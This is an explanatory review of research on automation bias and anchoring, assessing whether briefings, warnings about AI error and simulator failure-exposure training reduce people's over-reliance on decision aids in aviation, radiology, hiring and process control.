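# Does bias-awareness training reduce automation bias in professional decisions?

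## What are automation bias and anchoring, and what would training have to change?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a decision aid's output instead of seeking and weighing other available information. A decision aid is any system that alerts or advises the person making a decision, such as a warning light in a cockpit, software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, or a language model that suggests a diagnosis. Researchers first described the bias in aviation in the 1990s and later found it in medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

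Employers and regulators often respond to automation bias with training, such as a talk about the bias, a course on how AI systems fail, or simulator practice in which the aid gives wrong advice. It is hard to tell whether this training works because people casually use "automation bias" to mean a way of deciding, a lapse of attention or either of two kinds of mistake, and a course can change one of these without changing the others.

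### The terms, and where anchoring comes in

A driver who follows her satnav and no longer reads the road signs shows automation bias. The term describes how she decides, so it applies even when the route is good. If the satnav directs her past a no-entry sign and she follows it, she makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker didn't underline it.

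Complacency means checking an aid less than is needed to verify it, whether or not an error follows. In this literature, verification means looking up independent information to test the advice before acting on it. A driver who, after years with a reliable blind-spot light, has stopped turning her head before she changes lanes is complacent on every trip, even when the lane is empty.

Anchoring is the tendency of a first value or suggestion to draw later judgements towards it, whether it comes from a person or a machine. A buyer who sees an asking price of £9,000 before looking over a used car will tend to value the car more highly than if the asking price had been £6,000. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people evaluate AI-generated suggestions, takes the idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who wrote about it in 1974.

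Automation bias and anchoring overlap when advice comes before the person's own judgement. A doctor who reads "probably pneumonia" on a screen before seeing a patient may let the suggestion replace the examination, which is automation bias. Or she may examine the patient carefully but still lean further towards pneumonia than her findings warrant, which is anchoring. The chart looks the same in both cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists who work with AI, treats them as separate but related effects and notes that time pressure may influence both.

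One way to study anchoring is to vary when people see the AI's recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes an AI-first workflow, in which people see the recommendation at the start, from a human-first workflow, in which they commit to a provisional answer before seeing it. Earlier studies that it reviews reported anchoring more often when the AI went first. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment in clinical imaging, also found less reliance on wrong advice when people judged first, although it cites a previous experiment with a similar set-up that detected no anchoring. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the experimenters attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. This is a further hint that some "automation"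 bias is ordinary advice-taking. If that holds up, teaching people about AI's weaknesses addresses only part of the problem.

Automation bias and anchoring stop overlapping at omission errors, because an aid that fails to flag something supplies no value for a later estimate to drift towards. Instead, the aid changes where people look. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract of the work, adds that the readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second in those cases. The study is small, and the researchers packed the test set with AI errors, so the 32-point drop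 is not an estimate of the effect in a clinic. An unmarked scan could arguably act as an anchor by implying "normal", but the remedy would still differ. Forming an opinion before reading the advice may help against anchoring, but to avoid omissions a person has to keep searching all the material the aid didn't flag, in every case.

### What happened in the flight task

The standard demonstration of both kinds of error is an experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, gives the fullest account of the numbers.

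Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Most of their attention went to using a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with the symbol for their own aircraft. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons whenever gauges moved into a red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It gave correct prompts for 88 events, no prompt for six, and a directive that the map or the gauges contradicted for the other six. The experimenters told these students beforehand that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate.

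Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but 2.44 misses out of six means about 59% accuracy.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. The directive figures have no baseline, since the unaided students had no directives to follow.

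The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that the unaided students outperformed the others on a monitoring task, which is consistent with these totals only if it refers to the unprompted events. By subtraction, the aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided students on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the twelve where it was wrong or gave no prompt. On average, each failure therefore lost roughly four times as many correct responses as each correct prompt gained. If the students had gone on behaving the same way, the whole benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about one event in five, up from the actual one in eight. They might well have behaved differently with a worse aid, so this is only a rough estimate. The total also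 counts every event equally, although missing an engine fire is more serious than missing a map point.

Professionals do better than these undergraduates, who had only a few minutes of practice, but not by enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

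| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study. Experience helped, and inexperienced readers also strayed further than either of the more experienced groups when the suggestion was too high. But the best group, which had five readers, still misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

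However, part of the gap between the columns may come from correct suggestions improving the ratings, not from wrong ones harming them. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the experiment did not have radiologists read without the AI. Sánchez adds that the error rate, 12 in 40, was far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The design also cannot separate automation bias from anchoring, because a suggested category could pull a rating towards it. The experiment does show that years of practice at reading mammograms do not by themselves protect a reader from a wrong suggestion, so any training would have to add something that ordinary professional experience does not.

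### Why checking declines

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, offered the explanation that most later work builds on. The review also concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention links them.

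A person's readiness to rely on the aid depends on her attitudes, how reliable the aid has been, and the situation, especially how much else she has to do. When other tasks compete for her attention, she gives less of it to the raw information behind the aid's output. She may not look at the gauge, or she may look and give the reading too little weight. She is then already complacent, even if nothing bad has happened yet.

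When the aid is right, as it usually is, the unchecked decision turns out fine and she has saved some effort, so she has one more reason not to check next time. This loop reinforces itself as long as the aid keeps working. When the aid is wrong, her failure to check leads to an omission or commission error. If she notices the error, a corrective loop begins in which she trusts the aid less and checks more, at least for a time.

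The confirming loop runs far more often than the corrective one. A clerk who handles 20 cases a day with an aid that is wrong once in 200 would get about ten working days of confirmation for each failure. If nobody tells her about the failure, she will count it as confirmation too. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine soon finds out, but a radiologist who misses a small cancer may not hear of it for years, if ever, so the corrective loop gets little feedback.

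Some research directly supports the self-reinforcing loop. *Bias in the Loop* cites research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they met its strengths before its weaknesses. The mammography experiment deliberately created the same sequence by starting with ten correct suggestions. The flight task fits the loop less well. After the session, the aided students estimated that the aid had notified them of about 81% of events, when it had notified them of 94%, and they underrated the correctness of its directives by nearly as much. Yet they had followed most of its wrong directives. Low trust evidently was not enough to make them check for themselves, perhaps because the joystick task left them little attention to spare. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring also made more errors of both kinds, but they reported this feeling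 afterwards, and the correlation cannot show which came first.

Under this model, complacency is also not simply a fault, because attention is limited and someone who checked everything would lose most of the benefit of having an aid. So training has to get people to check in the right places, rather than as much as possible, and to keep doing so when they are busy and a long run of checks has found nothing.

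### What training might change

Researchers have tried four main forms of training, and each one acts on a different part of this process.

- A bias briefing describes the bias or tells people to verify, without practice on failures. It works, if it works, on the attitudes that people bring to the task.
- Failure exposure has the aid fail during training so that the trainee experiences it, for instance in a simulated process-control plant. It triggers the corrective loop deliberately.
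- AI-literacy training teaches how AI systems work, where they fail and how to judge their output. Its promise is better-aimed checking.
- Debiasing training tries to reduce a general error of judgement, such as anchoring, through explanation, practice or feedback. It need not involve a decision aid at all.

Bias-awareness training may change what people know, how far they trust the aid, how they verify its advice, and how many errors they make. A quiz can measure knowledge. Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales or by asking people to estimate the aid's reliability. Verification covers which gauges or records people consult before they act, and for how long. Researchers can count errors only by arranging for the aid to be wrong. Quizzes are easier to run than tests with planted errors, but the experiments give several reasons to doubt that the four outcomes change together.

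People can answer questions about an automated aid correctly and still follow it when it is wrong, so a written test may not detect the problem. In the flight task, every student who had the aid correctly recalled that the instruments were accurate, yet the group followed about two thirds of the directives that the instruments contradicted. Aviation Today describes the same pattern among trained pilots in simulated flights. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available besides the automated alert. Virtually all of the pilots still shut down an engine in response to a false alert, though they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the alert alone was not sufficient to diagnose a fire.

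More verification need not mean fewer errors either. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the aid is wrong, $v$ the chance that the person checks such a case, and $d$ the chance that a check leads her to the right decision. If unchecked wrong advice always ends in an error, then the share of all cases that end in error is

$$E = p\,(1 - v d)$$

Suppose training doubles the rate of checking, from $v = 0.3$ to $v = 0.6$. (These values are made up for illustration.) If a check nearly always settles the matter ($d = 0.9$), the error rate on wrong advice falls from 73% to 46%. If checks are hard to read ($d = 0.3$), it falls only from 91% to 82%. For a cockpit gauge that is always accurate, $d$ is near 0.9. For a faint shadow on a mammogram, it is probably closer to 0.3, and anchoring lowers it further because a person who has already seen the suggestion may interpret the shadow to fit it.

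A drop in one kind of error doesn't show that training has improved decisions overall. Commission and omission errors call for different habits, so teaching people to test each piece of advice may not help when no advice appears. Trainees can also avoid commission errors by distrusting everything, which leads to under-reliance, the rejection or neglect of correct advice. The unaided students in the flight task are an extreme example. They made no commission errors but gave five fewer correct responses than the aided students. A trial that measured only how often people followed wrong advice would count that result as a complete success, so trials also need to report how people responded to correct advice.

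A training effect found in a trial may not last (retention) or appear in tasks or settings that the training did not cover (transfer). Experiments need many failures in a short session to have enough to count. Failures made up 12 of 100 events in the flight task and 12 of 40 suggestions for the radiologists. A trainee who meets failures that often has good reason to stay alert, but at work she may wait weeks for the next one. Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts that her checking will decline in the meantime.

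## Does telling people about automation bias reduce it?

A briefing on automation bias probably makes people follow wrong advice less often. The best direct evidence is one experiment with students. The best-briefed group still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and the briefing made no measurable difference to omission errors. More recent experiments have tested warnings about the AI instead of its user, and their results are mixed.

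### Pilots who already knew

One reason to expect little from a briefing is that people who fall for automation bias often already know what the briefing would tell them. The clearest case comes from a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, with pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens and flight computers replace most of the dials. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in response to a fire alert already knew that the alert alone was not enough reason to do so.

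Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. When explaining their decisions, they mentioned signs they would have expected to see if the automation had been right. This is a problem for training because a pilot who believes she saw confirming evidence doesn't think she made an error, so she sees nothing to correct. A trainer who asks people afterwards whether they checked may also get a sincere yes from someone who did not.

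Instilling a sense of accountability is no easier than teaching people facts about the bias. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors, but when experimenters made pilots accountable, their performance did not change significantly.

### The briefing experiment

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) describes the most direct test of a bias briefing, and Skitka's final report to NASA gives the figures. The experiment shortened the flight task from eight flights to four. The 144 students formed 48 solo crews and 48 two-person crews. The aid again gave no prompt for six events and gave six wrong directives.

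As in the earlier experiment, every student heard that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate, so even the comparison group had been warned about the aid. The briefings differed in what else they included.

| Briefing | What students heard about checking | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | They could check directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
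| Verification | They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| Automation bias | They must check every directive, because people over-rely on aids and make omission and commission errors; how to avoid both | 2.59 |

The standard group's figure is close to the 3.92 that students averaged in the earlier flight experiment, so the baseline seems reliable. The bias briefing reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the standard briefing, which is a useful gain from a few minutes of talking. But students who received it still followed 43% of the directives that contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate, even though the experimenters had described this exact mistake to them.

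The result is less secure than the reported statistics suggest. Skitka reports an F of 12.80 for the effect of the briefing. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, so a larger value is stronger evidence of a real difference. But the reported means and standard deviations, with 32 crews per briefing, give an F of about 3.8. A value of 12.80 would be possible only if crew size, prompts or flight order explained most of the remaining variation, and she found that none of them had an effect. The numerator of F works out at 12.6, close to the reported value, so a copying error is one possible explanation.

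With an F of 3.8, the overall effect is still significant (p is about 0.03). People given the bias briefing made an average of 1.25 fewer errors out of six than those given the standard one, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1. Skitka reports that they also made significantly fewer errors than people simply ordered to verify, but on the printed means and standard deviations, chance could easily produce that difference of 0.72 errors. The experiment therefore supports a briefing that names the errors and orders people to check, but it is much weaker evidence that naming the errors adds anything to the order.

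Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unprompted events (omission errors), and no briefing changed that significantly, but a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. With 32 crews per briefing and results that varied this much, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an improvement only if it removed about two thirds of the omissions. About half the participants also made no omission errors, so they had no room to improve.

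Still, a briefing could plausibly work better on commission errors. A wrong directive on the screen can remind the student of what she heard about directives, but she gets no such reminder when the aid fails to announce an event. The bias briefing did tell students to monitor the system even without a prompt, so missing content does not explain the difference.

A reminder at the moment of decision also had no significant effect on commission errors. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive, right or wrong, so it did not indicate which ones to check.

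Adding a second person did not help either, as pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and buttons while the co-pilot helped to monitor and solved two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

These results may not apply to professionals, because the participants were students who had practised for only five minutes. They flew straight after the briefing, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last a week. The outcomes of interest were only the two kinds of error, and counting those would not reveal whether the briefed students had become slower to act on correct directives.

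There is less evidence from professionals. Skitka mentions a companion simulator study with pilots at NASA Ames, apparently the one with 48 airline pilots that Mosier and colleagues published in 2001. All of the pilots flew in two-person crews, so the study could not isolate the effect of a second crew member. Skitka concludes from the two studies together that automation bias remains a problem in crews. This shows that susceptibility is not limited to untrained students, but it does not give an estimate of how much a briefing would help a working pilot.

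### Why the reviews disagree

The published summaries of this research seem to contradict each other. According to the abstract of Skitka's 2000 article, training on automation bias reduced commission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concluded that training cannot prevent the bias. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, that a 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues lists training among the strategies that mitigate the bias.

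Most of the conflict comes from treating reducing automation bias and preventing it as the same thing. Skitka's briefing reduced one of the two kinds of error but prevented neither. The best-briefed students still followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives, down from 3.84. A reviewer could correctly cite this experiment to show either that training helps or that it does not eliminate automation bias.

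The rest of the conflict comes from using the word "training" for very different things. Kupfer and colleagues' summary of the earlier research puts Skitka's briefing, which was a talk, alongside process-control simulator exercises in which trainees experienced the aid's errors for themselves. A result for one kind of training doesn't establish whether the other works, so neither is enough to support a general claim about whether training works.

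The three claims differ in strength. The claim in the 2000 abstract has the clearest basis, a randomised comparison, but there was only one, it used students, and its statistics are weaker than they appear. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion is well supported if it means that a briefing does not eliminate the bias. This evidence does not show that briefings have no effect, or that no form of training could work.

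Goddard and colleagues' listing deserves the least weight here. Kupfer and colleagues summarise it in one sentence, which groups training with responsibility and information and does not identify the trials, the type of training or the type of error that improved. An employer who cites the listing to support an awareness talk would need to show that it refers to that kind of training.

### Warnings about the AI

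Participants in the two more recent studies heard that the AI makes mistakes, but not that people tend to over-rely on it. Skitka's standard group received the same kind of warning about mistakes and still followed 64% of the wrong directives, so such warnings probably don't work very well.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants looked at images of tissue and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. People working alone rarely got it wrong. In the first phase, a simulated AI labelled each of 60 images. It was wrong on ten, all of which had a 60 to 40 colour split in the same direction. In the second phase, participants classified 25 more images without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its mistake.

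The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of stating the AI's accuracy. One group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a general statement that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased and make erroneous recommendations. The third, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI. The table gives error rates on the type of image that the AI got wrong. (For the second experiment, the figures average the groups whose AI made false positives and those whose AI made false negatives.)

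| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In every comparison, the warned group did better than the unwarned one, but the results don't fully support the claims in the paper's abstract. Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between those two groups was not significant in their follow-up tests. The only significant gap was between "20% wrong" and no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. An earlier experiment by Kim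 and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, also found no difference between the two framings, although people accepted less of the AI's advice after either one than after no information. Giving people some information about reliability may help, but the wording probably makes little difference.

The general warning cut errors made with the AI on by over 12 percentage points in the second experiment, but by only 3 points in the third, a fall that was not statistically significant. Pooling the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of about 9 points, give or take 7. So the warning probably reduces these errors, but people who used the AI with a warning in the third experiment still made eight times as many of them as people who had never had the AI.

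The warning may do more to stop people from repeating the AI's mistake once it is off than to stop them from following it while it is on. Vicente and Matute argue this because, in the third experiment, the unwarned group made significantly more errors after the AI was turned off than the group that never had it, while the warned group did not. That argument is weak, because a group whose error rate falls between two others may not differ significantly from either. The direct comparison between warned and unwarned participants was not significant either. However, the gap between them was 9 points in the third experiment and 14 in the second. Pooled, that is about 12 points, give or take 6, which is slightly stronger evidence of a benefit than their own test provides, at least when the follow-up comes minutes later.

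In these experiments, too, people knew the AI made errors and followed them anyway. In the first, the group with no accuracy information gave the best estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, when the true figure was 17%) but also followed the most wrong advice. In the third, over 80% of both AI-assisted groups reported noticing errors, and their estimates of the error rate averaged about 20%. They still accepted about a third of the AI's wrong labels, on a task they could have done without it, so the problem was evidently not a belief that the AI was always right.

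Warned participants showed no sign of rejecting correct advice. On the mirror-image samples, which were similarly close calls but correctly labelled by the AI, warned and unwarned people made similar numbers of errors. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who can do the task alone lose little by ignoring the aid. A radiologist would lose more by distrusting a correct prompt about a faint shadow.

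### When people check more and choose no better

The Vicente and Matute experiments measured errors but not checking, because the evidence was already on the screen. Kupfer and colleagues measured both. Their 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, acted as hiring managers. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title.

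The control group read only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that an AI had produced the ratings, that such systems might make errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding. These instructions are close to Skitka's verification briefing, with a little AI literacy added. A third group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision. This did not significantly change their checking or their choices.

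The warning about errors did get people to look at more material. On the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages about the applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8.3 in the control group. On the second, the warned group spent about twice as long as the control group reading transcripts of conversations between applicants and a chatbot. But most of the other measures of checking did not differ significantly, and not all of them were higher in the warned group. On the first job, the warned group spent 121 seconds on the applicants' overview pages, compared with 234 in the control group.

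Warning people did not improve their choice of applicants. For the first job, the warned group picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants and the control group picked 4.10. For the second, the averages were 4.39 and 4.46. Neither difference was statistically significant.

One explanation is that the task was too easy. Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that a warning had little room to help, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Another is that some of the extra checking was in the wrong place. The planted errors could be found only in the applicants' profiles, one level above the chatbot transcripts. On the second job, the clearest change in behaviour was more time spent on the transcripts, which could not reveal any of the dashboard's mistakes. The advice to "check all relevant information" doesn't tell people which information is likely to expose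 an error.

Across all participants, those who opened more profile pages chose better applicants, but this may be because careful people do both. The experiment tested whether getting people to check more improves their choices. The warning led one group to open more pages, but that group did not choose better applicants.

The warned group was, however, more satisfied with its decisions, rating their quality at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for the control group. Part of this difference comes from the questionnaire itself, since two of its four items asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings unchecked. Even so, an employer who judged the warning by how staff rated their own decisions would have concluded that it worked.

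Kupfer and colleagues doubt that information alone is enough. They recommend repeating the warnings regularly and suggest deliberately building errors into the system and pointing out the ones people miss.

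## Does meeting the aid's failures in a simulator make people check more?

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had already tested Kupfer and colleagues' idea of planting errors in a system and letting people run into them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, a study of process control (supervising plant and machinery from a control panel), they trained engineering students on a simulated spacecraft whose diagnostic aid was sometimes wrong. These students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it could fail. Experiencing failures therefore probably adds something to a warning. But only 24 people took part, and the experiment did not establish that the extra checking led to fewer errors.

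Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had presented the work at a conference in 2006. The two publications cover the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### The spacecraft task

The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents the life-support system of a spacecraft cabin. Five subsystems normally keep oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within their target ranges without help. Occasionally a valve leaks or blocks, or a sensor breaks, and the operator has to work out what has gone wrong, control the affected subsystem by hand and order the right repair. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used much the same task in a companion experiment on missed alarms, and describe it in detail in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*.

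When the aid detects a fault, it raises an alarm, shows her a diagnosis and lists the steps to take. She clicks to acknowledge the alarm, then decides whether to check the diagnosis before sending the repair order. If the diagnosis was right, the repair takes 60 seconds and a success message appears. If it was wrong, the fault remains and she has to find the cause herself.

She can look up everything she needs for an independent check: tank levels, gas-flow rates in different parts of the system, and a graph of each parameter over the past four minutes. But each reading stays hidden until she clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds.

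The hidden readings make AutoCAMS useful for studying training, because a log file records which readings the operator opens and when. Researchers can therefore measure complacency directly, including on the many occasions when the aid is right and failing to check does no harm. In Skitka's flight task, the gauges were always in view, so the experimenters could count errors but could not tell whether a student had looked at a gauge before following a wrong directive.

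The operator also has two smaller tasks that take time from checking. Every 60 seconds she has to record the level of one parameter, and about once a minute, at an unpredictable moment, she has to click on a connection symbol as soon as it appears. These tasks give her a reason to skip a check, which is the condition under which Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts complacency. But they are less demanding than the joystick task in the flight simulation, and AutoCAMS operators can usually find a few seconds to check if they want to.

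### What the training added to a warning

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey told all 24 students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check its diagnoses. The students then practised with the aid on ten faults. It diagnosed all ten correctly for half the students and misdiagnosed two for the other half. Afterwards everyone worked with an aid that was right for some time and then, without warning, gave a wrong diagnosis.

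The experiment therefore compared a warning with a warning plus experience of failure. It had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the warning achieved alone. It is a fairly demanding test, because the experience of failure had to improve on a warning. It is also relevant to employers who already tell staff to verify and want to know whether simulator time is worth adding.

The two groups differed in more than whether they had met a failure, however, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to copy the training. The experience group also had better information about how often the aid failed. Suppose a student begins with no idea of the failure rate and learns only from what she sees. A standard rule for this situation, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of failure next time as

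$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

after $k$ failures in $n$ cases. A student who has seen no failures in ten cases should expect the next diagnosis to be wrong about 8% of the time (1 in 12). One who has seen two should expect 25% (3 in 12). On this reading, the experience group checked more because it had good reason to think the aid was three times as likely to be wrong, and a sentence stating the failure rate might have done part of the same work, as it seems to have done for Vicente and Matute's participants. A third group in the AutoCAMS experiment, told "two in ten" but shown only correct diagnoses, would have settled how much the experience itself contributed.

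The gap may also have arisen partly because the perfect practice run lowered checking in the warned group, as well as because the failures raised it in the experience group. Ten correct diagnoses in a row repeat the confirming loop ten times. The experiment did not measure how much people checked before they practised, so it cannot separate the two effects. If the perfect run did lower checking, an ordinary product demonstration, in which the aid always works, would make new users more complacent than they were before it.

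The wrong diagnoses also gave the experience group practice at finding a fault without a usable answer on the screen, so some of their later checking may reflect greater ease with the raw readings. A trainer who reproduces the whole exercise doesn't much need to know which of these effects produced the benefit. The cause matters more if she plans to save time by showing a video of somebody else's simulator session instead, since a video would remove the practice and perhaps the surprise.

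### How the researchers scored a check

To say that someone checked too little, the researchers first had to define a complete check. For each fault they listed the readings that an operator would need to open to confirm or reject the diagnosis. The verification score is the share of that list that she opened:

$$V = \frac{\text{relevant readings opened}}{\text{relevant readings needed}}$$

A score of 0 means she accepted the diagnosis without opening any of the readings, and a score of 1 means she opened them all. For the missed-alarm experiment, Bahner and colleagues specify that they count only the readings she opens after confirming the alarm and before sending the repair order.

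Suppose the aid diagnoses a leak in the oxygen supply, and a complete check needs five readings: the oxygen tank level, two flow rates, the oxygen graph and the pressure graph. The operator opens the tank level, one flow rate and the oxygen graph, so she scores 3 out of 5, or 0.6. She also opens the temperature graph, but this doesn't raise her score because it has no bearing on a leak. A second look at the tank level wouldn't raise it either. Operators therefore get no credit for checking in the wrong place, as the hiring managers did with the chatbot transcripts.

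The chance of catching a wrong diagnosis depends on which readings reveal the mistake, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance. The table assumes that the operator opens readings at random from the list of five and interprets them correctly.

| What exposes the wrong diagnosis | Chance of catching it, 3 of 5 opened | 4 of 5 opened |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two readings | 90% | 100% |
| One particular reading | 60% | 80% |
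| A comparison of two particular readings | 30% | 60% |

Real operators don't choose readings at random, and a good one opens the most informative reading first. Still, the last row is probably closest to the spacecraft task. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a later version of that task in *Misuse of automation*, and they explain that similar faults can be told apart only by the relation between readings. An operator who opens most of the list can then feel thorough and still have a poor chance of noticing the problem, and one more reading can double her chance. Training is therefore worth more than the change in score suggests if it moves people from a partial check to a complete one, and may be worth much less if their checks stay partial.

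The score's one serious gap is that it measures whether a person checks ($v$ in the earlier formula) but not whether the check leads her to the right decision ($d$), because the log file can't show whether she took in the readings she opened. Reichenbach and colleagues report that, across three experiments Manzey's group published in 2008, up to half of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

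### More checking, but fewer errors?

Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training looked at significantly more of the information they needed than students who had only been warned, but neither group checked completely. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey treat this shortfall as clear evidence of complacency. They describe exposure to failures as a suitable way to reduce the risk of complacency, though it might not remove it. Whether people should check every diagnosis completely is disputed, since they have a fair reason to save the effort when an aid is usually right.

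This is a better result than the briefings achieved, at least on checking. The warning in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment had no consistent effect on checking, whereas the AutoCAMS students checked more of the information that could expose a mistake. They had been trained to diagnose faults themselves, so they knew which readings were relevant to which fault. Failure exposure may need this knowledge to work, because a person who doubts an aid but doesn't know where its errors would show up won't know what to check.

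When the aid finally proposed a wrong diagnosis, five of the 24 students (21%) followed it. These five had checked less than the others. The other 19 rejected the diagnosis even though checking was generally incomplete, and Bahner, Hüper and Manzey conclude that complacency can lead to a commission error but does not always do so. The table helps explain this, since a partial check often happens to include the reading that matters.

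The experiment supports the claim that experiencing the aid's failures increases checking, because participants were randomly assigned to experience them or not. But checking more was only correlated with making fewer errors. The five who erred may have checked less because they were less interested or less confident with the system, and the same traits could have led them to accept a wrong diagnosis however many readings they opened. The findings therefore don't establish that experiencing failures reduces errors.

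The experiment shows no benefit from the training on errors themselves. The significant effect that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey report is on complacency. Bahner and colleagues later described the 2006 version as a test of how exposure to the aid's failures affects both complacency and commission errors, but the only effect of training on diagnoses that they reported was more thorough cross-checking.

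The experiment could easily have missed a benefit, though. With only five errors and 12 students in each group, the difference between the groups could reach statistical significance only if all five errors fell in the warned group. A split of four to one would mean a quarter as many errors after failure exposure, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 32% of the time. Testing the effect on errors properly would take a far larger experiment. The closest so far is Reichenbach and colleagues' study of 88 students, in which those who met a failure early in their actual use of the aid were less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis (4.5% against 20.4%).

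The 21% figure is also weak evidence of how common such errors are. With 24 people, the true rate for students like these could plausibly be from 9% to 40%, and across the group's three 2008 experiments, the share who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to 75%. The figure isn't comparable with the error rates in Skitka's flight task, because the AutoCAMS students faced a single wrong diagnosis and had more time to examine it.

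Extra checking should take time, and an employer would want to know how much. Reichenbach and colleagues found that students who had met an early failure opened more of the relevant readings but did not take significantly longer to accept or reject a diagnosis. That is encouraging, but opening a reading in this simulator takes only one click. The same increase in checking would take much more time for a doctor who has to order another test or a recruiter who has to telephone a former employer.

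The training also seems to have had no effect on how people behaved when no alarm was showing. In an exploratory analysis for the 2006 paper, students who had encountered wrong diagnoses did not look at the readings more often than the others during these periods. They had become more careful about the aid's diagnoses but not about problems it might have missed. Skitka's bias briefing had a similarly uneven result.

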